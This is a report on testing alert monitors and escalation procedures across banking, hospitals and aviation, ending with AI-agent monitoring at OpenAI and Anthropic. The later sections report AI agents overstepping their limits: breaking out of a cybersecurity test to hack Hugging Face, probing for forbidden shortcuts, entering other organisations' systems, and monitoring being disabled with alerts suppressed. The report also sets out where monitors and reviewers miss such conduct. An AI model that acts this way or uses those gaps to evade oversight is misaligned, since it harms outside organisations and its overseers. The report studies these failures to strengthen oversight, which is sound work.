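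5. The team reads a random sample of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold.

Banks call the last step below-threshold testing. It matters because the 40 known problems are only the ones somebody noticed. If 1,000 transcripts scored 6, and the team reads 200 of them and finds four unauthorised changes nobody knew about, the 1,000 probably contain about 20. The monitor then caught at most 30 of about 60 bad transcripts, which is 50% instead of 75%.

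The sample also helps the team decide whether to lower the threshold. At least 2% of the transcripts that scored 6 seem to be bad. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a needless stoppage, acting is worthwhile when the chance that a transcript is bad is above 0.99%, so the team should lower the threshold to 6. The team can't use the 5.7% figure for this decision, because it describes the transcripts the monitor already flags, and a lower threshold would add less suspicious ones.

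A backtest has two common alternatives. In a silent trial, the monitor runs on live events but nobody acts on its flags. Duke's hospital did this in the three months before it launched Sepsis Watch. In a planted test, the team creates the problems itself.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Quick, because the events have already happened | The team may have designed the monitor around these cases, and the recorded outcomes may be wrong |
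| Silent trial | Nobody can fit the monitor to events that have not happened yet | Slow, and real problems go ahead while the monitor is silent |
| Planted cases | The team knows for certain which cases are bad | Invented problems may be easier to spot than real ones |

### A bank that stopped testing

U.S. Bank capped its alerts to suit its staffing and had good evidence from below-threshold tests that the caps were too low. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, the bank set its monitor to raise a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. It also capped the six detection scenarios, out of 22, that raised the most alerts. The bank had about 30 investigators, and an employee's notes described the number of alerts they worked on as increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". New York's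 Part 504 now requires the banks it covers to document such thresholds.

Starting in 2007, investigators examined samples of transactions just below the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested in the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, which banks must send to the government. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the tests regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%.

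Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped because the tests showed it was failing to deal with an ongoing problem. In 2009 the officer in charge of the programme had warned that a regulator could use the results to argue that the bank should investigate more alerts.

The bank later re-analysed the six months before it began fixing its monitoring. The re-analysis produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. That is roughly nine reports for every 100 alerts, far below the 50% that staff had found. The most likely explanation is that transactions just below a threshold are more suspicious than those further down. The re-analysis may also have covered other faults, and one report can cover several alerts. A below-threshold test is therefore useful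 for deciding whether to move the threshold a little, but it is a poor guide to how much the monitor is missing overall. Even at 9%, investigating the extra alerts was worthwhile if missing a suspicious customer was more than about ten times as bad as a needless investigation.

Sampling from just below the limits also misses some kinds of gap. After an account raised an alert, the bank's software blocked any more alerts from it for 90 days, however suspicious it looked. In 2013, a review of three scenarios found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. The monitor didn't cover money transfers by people who weren't customers. FinCEN also describes a review of wire transfers in which the monitor had flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank had examined fewer than 100.

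U.S. Bank's regulator had recommended independent testing of the monitor, but the employee who managed it wrote the tests himself and asked a colleague to review them. The bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million in penalties in 2018, and the bank paid FinCEN another $70 million.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

A monitor can also do well in its developer's tests and badly elsewhere. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

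The usual measure of such models is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Epic's figure | Figure from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at the University of Michigan, 0.65 on average across 11 sites |
| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 across four health systems |

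The Michigan figure comes from a 2021 study by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, which covered nearly 40,000 hospital stays. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five and was right in 12% of those alerts. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not been treated promptly by doctors, so the alerts added little to what doctors already suspected.

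Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by using signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan researchers left out scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh said the two groups defined sepsis and its timing differently, but did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

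In a 2024 study from the same university, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians already suspected sepsis. Smith explains in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* that predictions after that point are unlikely to make a difference to the patient. The Duke doctor suspected that Sepsis Watch had the same problem, since its calls seemed to follow the doctor's own orders for blood cultures. A monitor will score higher on a backtest for repeating what reviewers already know unless the team removes that information from the past cases.

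Outside studies sometimes support developers' figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's models. A model that predicts when patients will deteriorate had an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported. But one that predicts death had 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89, and version 1 of the sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study.

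The second version of the sepsis model did much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, after each of the four health systems had adjusted it using data from its own past patients. The results were close to Epic's figures or better.

Hospitals still couldn't use each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. If the first had used 37, it would have missed many more cases. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%.

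Both of those measures also leave out some patients with sepsis. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients because the model is unreliable for them. Catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of all the patients with sepsis.

The 13–26% figure counts each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Of the scores above the threshold, only 2–4% came in the four hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate only one score per patient, such as the highest. A nurse who received every high score would find the monitor far less accurate than such studies suggest.

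### Outcomes that depend on reviewers

A backtest compares flags with recorded outcomes, which often come from the reviewers. Suppose a monitor raised 1,000 flags last year, of which 100 were correct. Reviewers overrode 60 of the correct ones and nobody followed up, so the log lists those 60 as false. With only 40 flags logged as correct, the monitor appears to be right 4% of the time instead of 10%.

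A team that uses this log to choose a new monitor will make matters worse. A monitor that flags the 60 overridden cases will seem to make 60 mistakes, while one that doesn't flag them will seem more accurate. The new monitor will then tend to miss whatever the old reviewers dismissed. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, dismissed correct flags about flawed training environments as false positives. Until the company found the mistake, a backtest using those decisions would have counted those correct flags as errors.

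The sepsis study had a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If a doctor wrongly dismissed an alert and ordered neither, the patient was counted as not having sepsis and the alert as false. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert count as correct. This second effect was probably small, because the number of sepsis cases was similar to earlier years and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

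Acting on a flag can hide that it was correct. If a reviewer pauses a coding agent just before it makes a damaging change to a live system, the logs show no damage, and someone who looks only at the logs may record the flag as a false alarm.

One remedy is to have somebody who doesn't know the original decision re-examine a random sample of overridden flags. In the example above, 60 of the 960 flags logged as false were correct. A careful review of 100 of those 960 would find about six correct flags, enough to show that something was wrong with the log.

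Behaviour can also change after the team collects its cases. Money launderers who learn a threshold will keep their deposits below it. AI models change even faster. OpenAI found that one model probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts increasingly often during a training run. A backtest on early transcripts would have understated how often reviewers would soon see it.

### What OpenAI's new monitor would have caught

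In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI stated in its August technical report that its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

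This is a backtest on a single case, and OpenAI revised and greatly expanded this monitoring after the incident. Even if nobody adjusted the monitor to this incident in particular, the company chose the improvements knowing how the agents had behaved and what its old monitoring had missed. The result is reassuring about a repeat of the same behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of breakout.

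A claim that a monitor would have caught an incident also means little without the monitor's false positive rate. A monitor that flags 1% of transcripts at random has an 87% chance of flagging at least one transcript in an incident that involves 200. OpenAI reserves its pages for the most severe alerts, so far fewer than 1% of transcripts should trigger one. But a security team that got several false pages a night might not have taken the right one seriously. And a page would have prevented the breach only if the team had then stopped the test, which staff had declined to do after an alert in June.

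OpenAI also reported a test of auto-review, a tool in which a second model checks an agent's risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI had described auto-review in April, before the incident, so this is the more convincing of the two results, provided the company tested a version it had not changed since then.

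Monitors look better when tested on past incidents because their designers already know what happened, so a failure on such a test is strong evidence against the monitor. When new monitors missed Anthropic's most serious security incident, the company learned more than it would have if they had caught it. A team can make a success more meaningful by designing the monitor using some past incidents and testing it on others that the designers have not seen. Few AI companies have had enough serious incidents to do this well.

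### Whether reviewers believe a stated accuracy

Once a team has tested its monitor, it can tell reviewers how accurate the monitor is. In 2019, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach reported experiments in which people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. The observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated accuracy.

Giving people a figure can also change their behaviour without improving it. In the alarm experiments, students who were told what share of alarms were true responded to that same share of alarms.

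Stating the monitor's accuracy may help most when correct flags are rare. A reviewer who knows the true figure has a reason to see a long run of false flags as normal, rather than conclude that the monitor never works. None of these experiments tested this with a figure as low as the 0.9% in the worked example.

Reviewers also need a figure for the share of flags that are correct in their own organisation, preferably for the kind of flag they are reviewing. A doctor who heard that Epic's first sepsis model was "76–83%" accurate might expect about four in five alerts to be right, but at Michigan about one in eight was.

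### Planting cases to test people as well as monitors

Planted cases avoid the problem of unreliable outcomes, because the team knows what it planted. But a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. If a monitor misses a share q of real problems, its chance of catching all of 100 planted ones is

(1 − q)^100.

A monitor that misses 3% of problems has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 planted cases, so a monitor that catches all 100 could still plausibly have a miss rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after n tests with no misses is 3 ÷ n, so a team would need about 3,000 planted cases, all caught, to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The cases also have to resemble real problems and differ from each other, because repeating one trick a hundred times tests much less than trying a hundred different ones.

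A planted case can test the reviewers too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout their agents' work. The companies would then report the share that got past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray screens of airport staff and measures how often the staff notice them. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results the regulators know but the laboratories don't.

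AI companies have begun to test their monitors this way. Apollo Research, for example, has planted failures in real agent transcripts. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the flags. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts was similar to such a test, but it used paid testers instead of the company's own reviewers.

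Testing the monitor and the reviewers separately can miss flaws that are lost between them. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. The monitor flags 160, an automated filter passes 40 of those to people, and the reviewers recognise 30. The monitor scores 80% and the reviewers score 75%, but the company catches only 15% of the flaws. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 20%. If the filter passed on 120 flaws, and the reviewers had time to judge them as well as before, the company would catch 45%.

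Such a test may be hard to run at the scale of a large AI company. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. If those 50 were picked at random, a planted flaw that the monitors flagged would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. A filter looks for the most worrying cases, so the real odds should be better, but the company might still have to plant many flaws to learn anything about its reviewers. It could instead put some flaws directly into the review queue, but ten a week would take up a fifth of the reviewers' reading and would not test the earlier stages.

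The results will probably be too favorable because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted flaws also make correct flags more common than usual, and in the alarm experiments people responded more when more of the alarms were true. That effect could be a reason to keep planting flaws outside formal tests, since reviewers who rarely see a real problem would get practice and feedback.

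The queue also needs planted cases that look suspicious but are harmless, to identify reviewers who escalate everything. Somebody has to reveal each planted case before a reviewer halts a colleague's real work because of it.

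## Escalation procedures: who must act, by when, and what happens by default

Even if a monitor finds a real problem and a reviewer recognises it, the harm still goes ahead if nobody has the job of stopping it. An escalation procedure gives someone that job. The table uses invented entries to show the six parts of a procedure for the coding agent that changes live systems without permission.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
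|---|---|---|
| Severity level | Which flags need a fast response | High: the agent may have changed a live system |
| Recipient | Who has to decide | The engineer on call for that system, then a named deputy |
| Deadline | How long they have | 15 minutes |
| Authority | What they may stop without asking anyone | The agent, but not the whole project |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides in time | The agent pauses |
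| Cancellation | How to call off the response | One message to everyone who received the flag |

Most of the evidence on whether these parts change people's behavior comes from hospitals. The studies often changed several parts at once, and none of the studies below isolates the effect of a deadline.

### Severity levels

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same drug-interaction checking service. One displayed alerts differently by severity, and the other did not. Across 71,350 alerts over a year, doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with severity levels and 10% at the other.

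Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second. But the first hospital used hard stops, which block the order, for these alerts, so its doctors had no choice. The moderately severe alerts are a better test of whether severity levels persuade people, and doctors complied with 29% of those at the first hospital and 10% at the second. This is encouraging, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a doctor who obeyed a false alert counted as complying.

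A later review, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), was less favourable. It examined 39 studies of drug alerts, excluding hard stops. Prescribers did not appear to accept more alerts when the alerts had severity levels, required a reason for an override, or included a button that made the suggested correction.

A severity label also has to be accurate, because reviewers can't use it to prioritize if every flag gets the top level. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts at a large teaching hospital, all labelled "very severe". One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of them. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, so most of the alerts probably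 did not deserve the label.

### Who receives the flag

In Hussain and colleagues' review, matching alerts to people's jobs was the only change that seemed to raise acceptance. This mainly meant sending some alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber. Prescribers accepted about 39% of the advice when a pop-up interrupted them and 62% when it reached them in other ways. The comparison draws on 22 studies, only four of which sent alerts to pharmacists.

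Hussain and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist's message is more polite than a pop-up, that doctors already consult pharmacists about drugs, and that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts. The filtering matters most for judging the result, because if pharmacists pass on only correct alerts, prescribers may accept more of them without having become any better at judging alerts. Patients would still benefit, but the pharmacists' time costs money.

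The hospital with the "very severe" alerts used the opposite order and got a similar result. Pharmacists stepped in only after prescribers had overridden an alert, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations.

For flags about AI agents, the closest equivalent to a pharmacist might be an engineer who knows the affected system and can check its logs before contacting the agent's user. The Duke nurses who phoned doctors about sepsis did much the same job.

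### Removing the option to override

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger measure at two Philadelphia hospitals. It was meant to keep patients from taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that makes dangerous bleeding more likely when the two are combined. The measure blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop". In the control group, the hospitals' pharmacists intervened as usual.

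The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the blocked group succeeded, compared with 13.5% of the 148 in the control group. After about six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the blocked group had temporarily gone without a drug they needed. None was harmed. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

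The block produced roughly 85 more successful responses than the usual procedure would have, or about 21 for each delay. This ratio doesn't show whether the block was worthwhile, because many patients who take both drugs never bleed and some need both, so a successful response did not always prevent harm. The two hospitals later had a pharmacist phone whenever someone ordered the pair, and about 300 patients a year still received both.

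The trial is a reason not to assume that blocking an action is safe. Stopping a drug leaves the patient untreated, whereas stopping a coding agent from changing a live system usually leaves the system as it was. But if the agent is halfway through moving a database, or is repairing a fault that is already hurting customers, stopping it could do harm, as stopping a drug can.

Blocks also lead people to look for ways around them. Bresnick, in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, describes a Yale review of 32 articles. In three of the four studies that compared them, hard stops worked better than warnings people could dismiss, but none of the four compared how often patients were harmed. In another study, clinicians avoided a note template because it contained a hard stop. In yet another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below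 the level that triggered one. An organisation that counted only blocked actions would miss both kinds of evasion, and the false data could distort the next backtest.

### Sending an alert straight to a response team

A procedure can leave the decision to people but ensure that the right people hear about the flag at once. Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied this at 11 New Jersey hospitals that used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that software recalculates every 15 minutes from 31 items in a patient's record, such as pulse, laboratory results and age.

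A score of 60 or more triggers a red alert. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital group chose to send these alerts to the rapid response team, which brings critical-care skills to patients outside intensive care, instead of to the patient's own doctor or bedside nurse. The alert goes to the team's phones. The software suppresses it if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving only comfort care, or has had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

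The score only notifies the team, which then decides whether to act. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The share of hospital stays with a team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so most high-risk stays still had none. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

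The rise in activations is fairly good evidence that the new procedure changed what staff did. The fall in deaths is harder to interpret, because the study compared patients before and after the change and did not assign them at random. The raw death rates imply 24% lower odds of dying after the change. Adjusting for patients' risks reduces this to 18%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients. The adjustment may have missed other differences.

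Besides changing the alert, the hospitals also trained staff. *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026) reports that they standardised their response teams and made sure a full team was available at all hours. A better-staffed team might have saved lives without any software, and the researchers credit all the changes together.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more activations and, after adjustment, about three fewer deaths. If the extra activations explained the whole improvement, one in four of them would have saved a life, which would be remarkable for a bedside visit. Teams may also have seen some patients earlier than they otherwise would have, but something else probably helped too.

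*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the same score with a design better suited to finding causes. It compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are about equally ill, but only the patients above the threshold set off an alert, so a sudden difference between the groups is probably due to the alert and the response to it. At the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide plausible range of 0.8 to 20.1 points.

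In that hospital, fewer calls to the response team counted as a success, while in New Jersey more calls were a sign that the procedure was working. Both readings can be right, because the first hospital's alert brought the ward's nurses and doctors together, and they may have dealt with problems before anyone needed the team. The number of escalations alone is therefore as ambiguous as an override rate.

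Randomised trials give firmer evidence that warnings about patients can save lives. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial in 74 hospital units, where 0.55% of patients died when staff had an early-warning system and 0.95% died when they did not. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days when physicians received warnings based on an AI reading of the heart's electrical activity, compared with 4.3% when they did not. Both trials compared warnings with no warnings, so they can't show whether it matters who receives them.

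Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Uncontrolled comparisons probably make alerts look somewhat better than they are.

When staff don't have to respond to flags, they leave many unanswered. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, an alert prompted a review that staff were free to skip. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, 48.4% were reassessed or treated within 24 hours. About 1% of those patients had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2% of the rest. The difference may reflect which patients staff chose to reassess or treat.

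A team that must look at every alert also needs the number of alerts to be manageable. At Duke University Hospital, a system that predicts patient deterioration sends one charge nurse 8.7 notifications a day, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. A nurse can read that many. The monitor in the worked example raised 10,089 flags, which would be too many whoever received them.

### Instructions that pilots must obey

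Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that gives the crew instructions as well as warnings. If two aircraft are on course to come dangerously close, usually within about 35 seconds, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended. The other aircraft, a Boeing cargo jet, was also descending, following its own TCAS instruction. The two collided, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

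International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. The case for obedience is unusually strong here because pilots have no time to check, a needless climb does little harm, and each crew's instruction is safe only if the other crew also obeys its own.

Pilots still don't always comply. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, used radar data from the Boston area to study how crews responded to instructions to climb. Only 13% responded as promptly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved the opposite way. Some of those pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to climb. The data were collected after the Überlingen collision,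 and without comparable earlier figures they can't show whether stricter rules improved compliance.

A binding instruction settles which order has priority, but organisations still have to measure whether people follow it. Few flags about AI agents meet the conditions that justify obeying them without checking. The exceptions are flags that require an action as brief and harmless as an aircraft's change of altitude, which might include a short pause of the agent.

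### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student as possibly carrying a gun. He was holding a bag of crisps. The school district's security staff looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert within about two minutes.

The principal, apparently unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student. Omnilert, which makes the system, maintained that the process had worked as intended because the software had passed a possible threat to people for rapid verification.

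That is true of the part that Omnilert supplied. The people who verified the alert also quickly made the right decision. But the alert had reached the principal separately, and she could start a police response without their agreement. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the flag, and anyone about to act on the flag should have to check whether it has been cancelled.

The severity of the response made the gap worse. Sending armed officers to a child is much riskier than pausing, since a mistake could end in a shooting. The image was available from the start, and looking at it again before calling the precinct would have taken seconds.

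### OpenAI's decision not to call the police

In the other case, people examined a flag and chose a limited response. The flag concerned a ChatGPT user, not misbehaviour by an AI. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an account for conversations about gun violence. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against alerting the police and banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

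OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It had also worried that too many referrals would send police to the homes of young people who posed no danger. After the shooting, it loosened its criteria and said it would have referred the account under the new ones.

The outcome alone does not prove that the threshold was wrong. To judge that, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming and what their users went on to do. If one such account in 1,000 belonged to a future killer, referring them all would mean 999 needless police inquiries for each correct one. That could easily be worthwhile if the police made a careful phone call, but it is much less clear if they sent armed officers to the door.

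The word "imminent" may have been a bigger weakness than the level of proof, since the attack came about eight months after the ban. A company that sees only a user's messages will rarely know when the user means to act, so a rule that requires imminence will exclude many dangerous people who haven't set a date.

The response also did not match the danger. Banning an account does nothing to stop someone from using a gun, and OpenAI later found that this user had opened a second account. Employees who wanted a referral could argue for one, but they could not make the decision. A procedure could let any reviewer who sees a possible threat to life send the case to an outside specialist, so that internal disagreement leads to a further check instead of ending the matter.

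### Continue or pause

A procedure needs a rule for flags that nobody decides on in time. Under "continue unless shown dangerous", the agent carries on and every undecided flag is ignored, whereas "pause unless shown harmless" stops the agent on every undecided flag without anyone checking it. A team can choose between these rules with the cost threshold from earlier, using the cost of a pause instead of the cost of stopping the work altogether.

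If a pause is a tenth as bad as a cancellation, pausing instead of cancelling lowers the monitor's break-even point in the worked example from a harm about 111 times as bad as a cancellation to one about 11 times as bad.

Suppose the team in the worked example makes a decision on 1,000 randomly chosen flags out of 10,089 before the deadline. About 81 of the remaining 9,089 flags are correct. Cancelling a task wastes five hours of work, and pausing it wastes 30 minutes.

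| Default for the 9,089 undecided flags | Real problems that go ahead | Harmless work lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues | 81 | None |
| The agent pauses for 30 minutes, then someone decides | None, if they decide correctly | About 4,500 hours |
| The company cancels the task | None | About 45,000 hours |

The middle row is a compromise that depends on somebody being free after 30 minutes, and this team already had no time for those flags. If nobody comes, the pause becomes a cancellation, unless the agent resumes automatically, in which case the default is to continue after a delay. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule, described in the next section, also depends on somebody being free to decide.

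One option is to pause by default only for the flags most likely to be correct. In the earlier split of the same flags, 1,000 were "likely" and 60 of those were correct. Pausing only for those 1,000 would delay 940 harmless tasks by a total of 470 hours, or about eight hours for each real problem stopped. Another option is to block only the risky action, so that the coding agent could keep writing tests while its request to change the live system waits.

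The default also matters when a reviewer investigates a flag and still can't tell whether it is correct. In the sample documentation, a flag had a 30% chance of being correct once the reviewer had ruled out a test copy. If the live system's logs are missing, the reviewer can't establish whether the agent did harm. Under "continue unless shown dangerous", the agent keeps running. At a 30% chance, that is the wrong choice whenever a missed harm is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless stoppage.

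"Pause unless shown harmless" is not always the safer rule. Michigan's fraud system in effect applied it to people's benefits, and patients in Strom's trial went without drugs they needed. The rule works best when the work can wait, a pause leaves things as they were, and the people held up can quickly reach someone with the authority to end the pause.

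## What has happened to flags about AI misbehaviour

There is much less evidence on flags about AI agents than on hospital alarms or fraud alerts. Most of it is a few counts and several incident accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published about themselves in 2026. The most detailed account is OpenAI's technical report on how its agents came to breach Hugging Face, which lets readers follow individual alerts from the first warning to the decision.

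### How many flags people read

In March 2026, OpenAI reported about 1,000 flags of moderate severity from tens of millions of internal coding sessions. Pistillo and colleagues infer that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the sessions for review. One person spending 15 minutes on each flagged session could read 1,000 of them in about six working weeks.

Anthropic's numbers, given earlier, are much larger. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those after filtering. At 15 minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take about 625 full-time staff. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies that they cover 50 to 100 million a week.

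OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of flags are not comparable. OpenAI's covers only flags of moderate severity, while Anthropic's appears to cover everything its monitors marked before any filtering. A company that counted every flag would look worse than one that counted only the stronger ones, even if their agents behaved identically.

The two Anthropic figures also come from different documents. The figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The number of flags comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released on 17 September, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Between the two, on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. Some of the flags may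 therefore come from uses that the monitors did not cover when Anthropic counted its reviews, so "one flag in 2,000" is only a rough estimate of the share that people read.

Anthropic had given the same figure of about 50 a week in April, but its agents were doing far more by August, when about 30,000 were working at any one time. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its Claude models rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the amount of human reading stayed flat, the filter must have been removing a growing share of what the monitors could see. That is fine if the filter improved, but we can't tell from Anthropic's counts whether it did.

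If people read 50 transcripts a week, they can see every correct flag only if no more than 50 of the week's 100,000 flags are correct, or one in 2,000. If 0.9% were correct, as in the worked example, there would be 900 correct flags a week, and even a perfect filter would leave 850 of them for software to deal with alone. Many of those might be trivial, and several might come from the same problem, so reading one could uncover the rest.

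The counts also leave out anything the monitors did not process, so a low count could mean that the agents behaved well or that a monitor was switched off. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026), in its reading of the August report, notes that roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agent software passes at some point through the monitor that reads both prompts and answers, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. This weakness is not only theoretical, since OpenAI published a misalignment report in October about monitoring being disabled and its alerts suppressed.

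Anthropic found its most serious incidents by searching old transcripts. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Staff found it in August, about seven months after it happened, partly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had asked for the files.

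### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet. The table is based on OpenAI's account of what people and monitors noticed and what the company then did.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
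|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The account describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
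| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, an alert led responders to find that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version in place |
| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not detect its agents breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the evaluation runs five and a half hours later |

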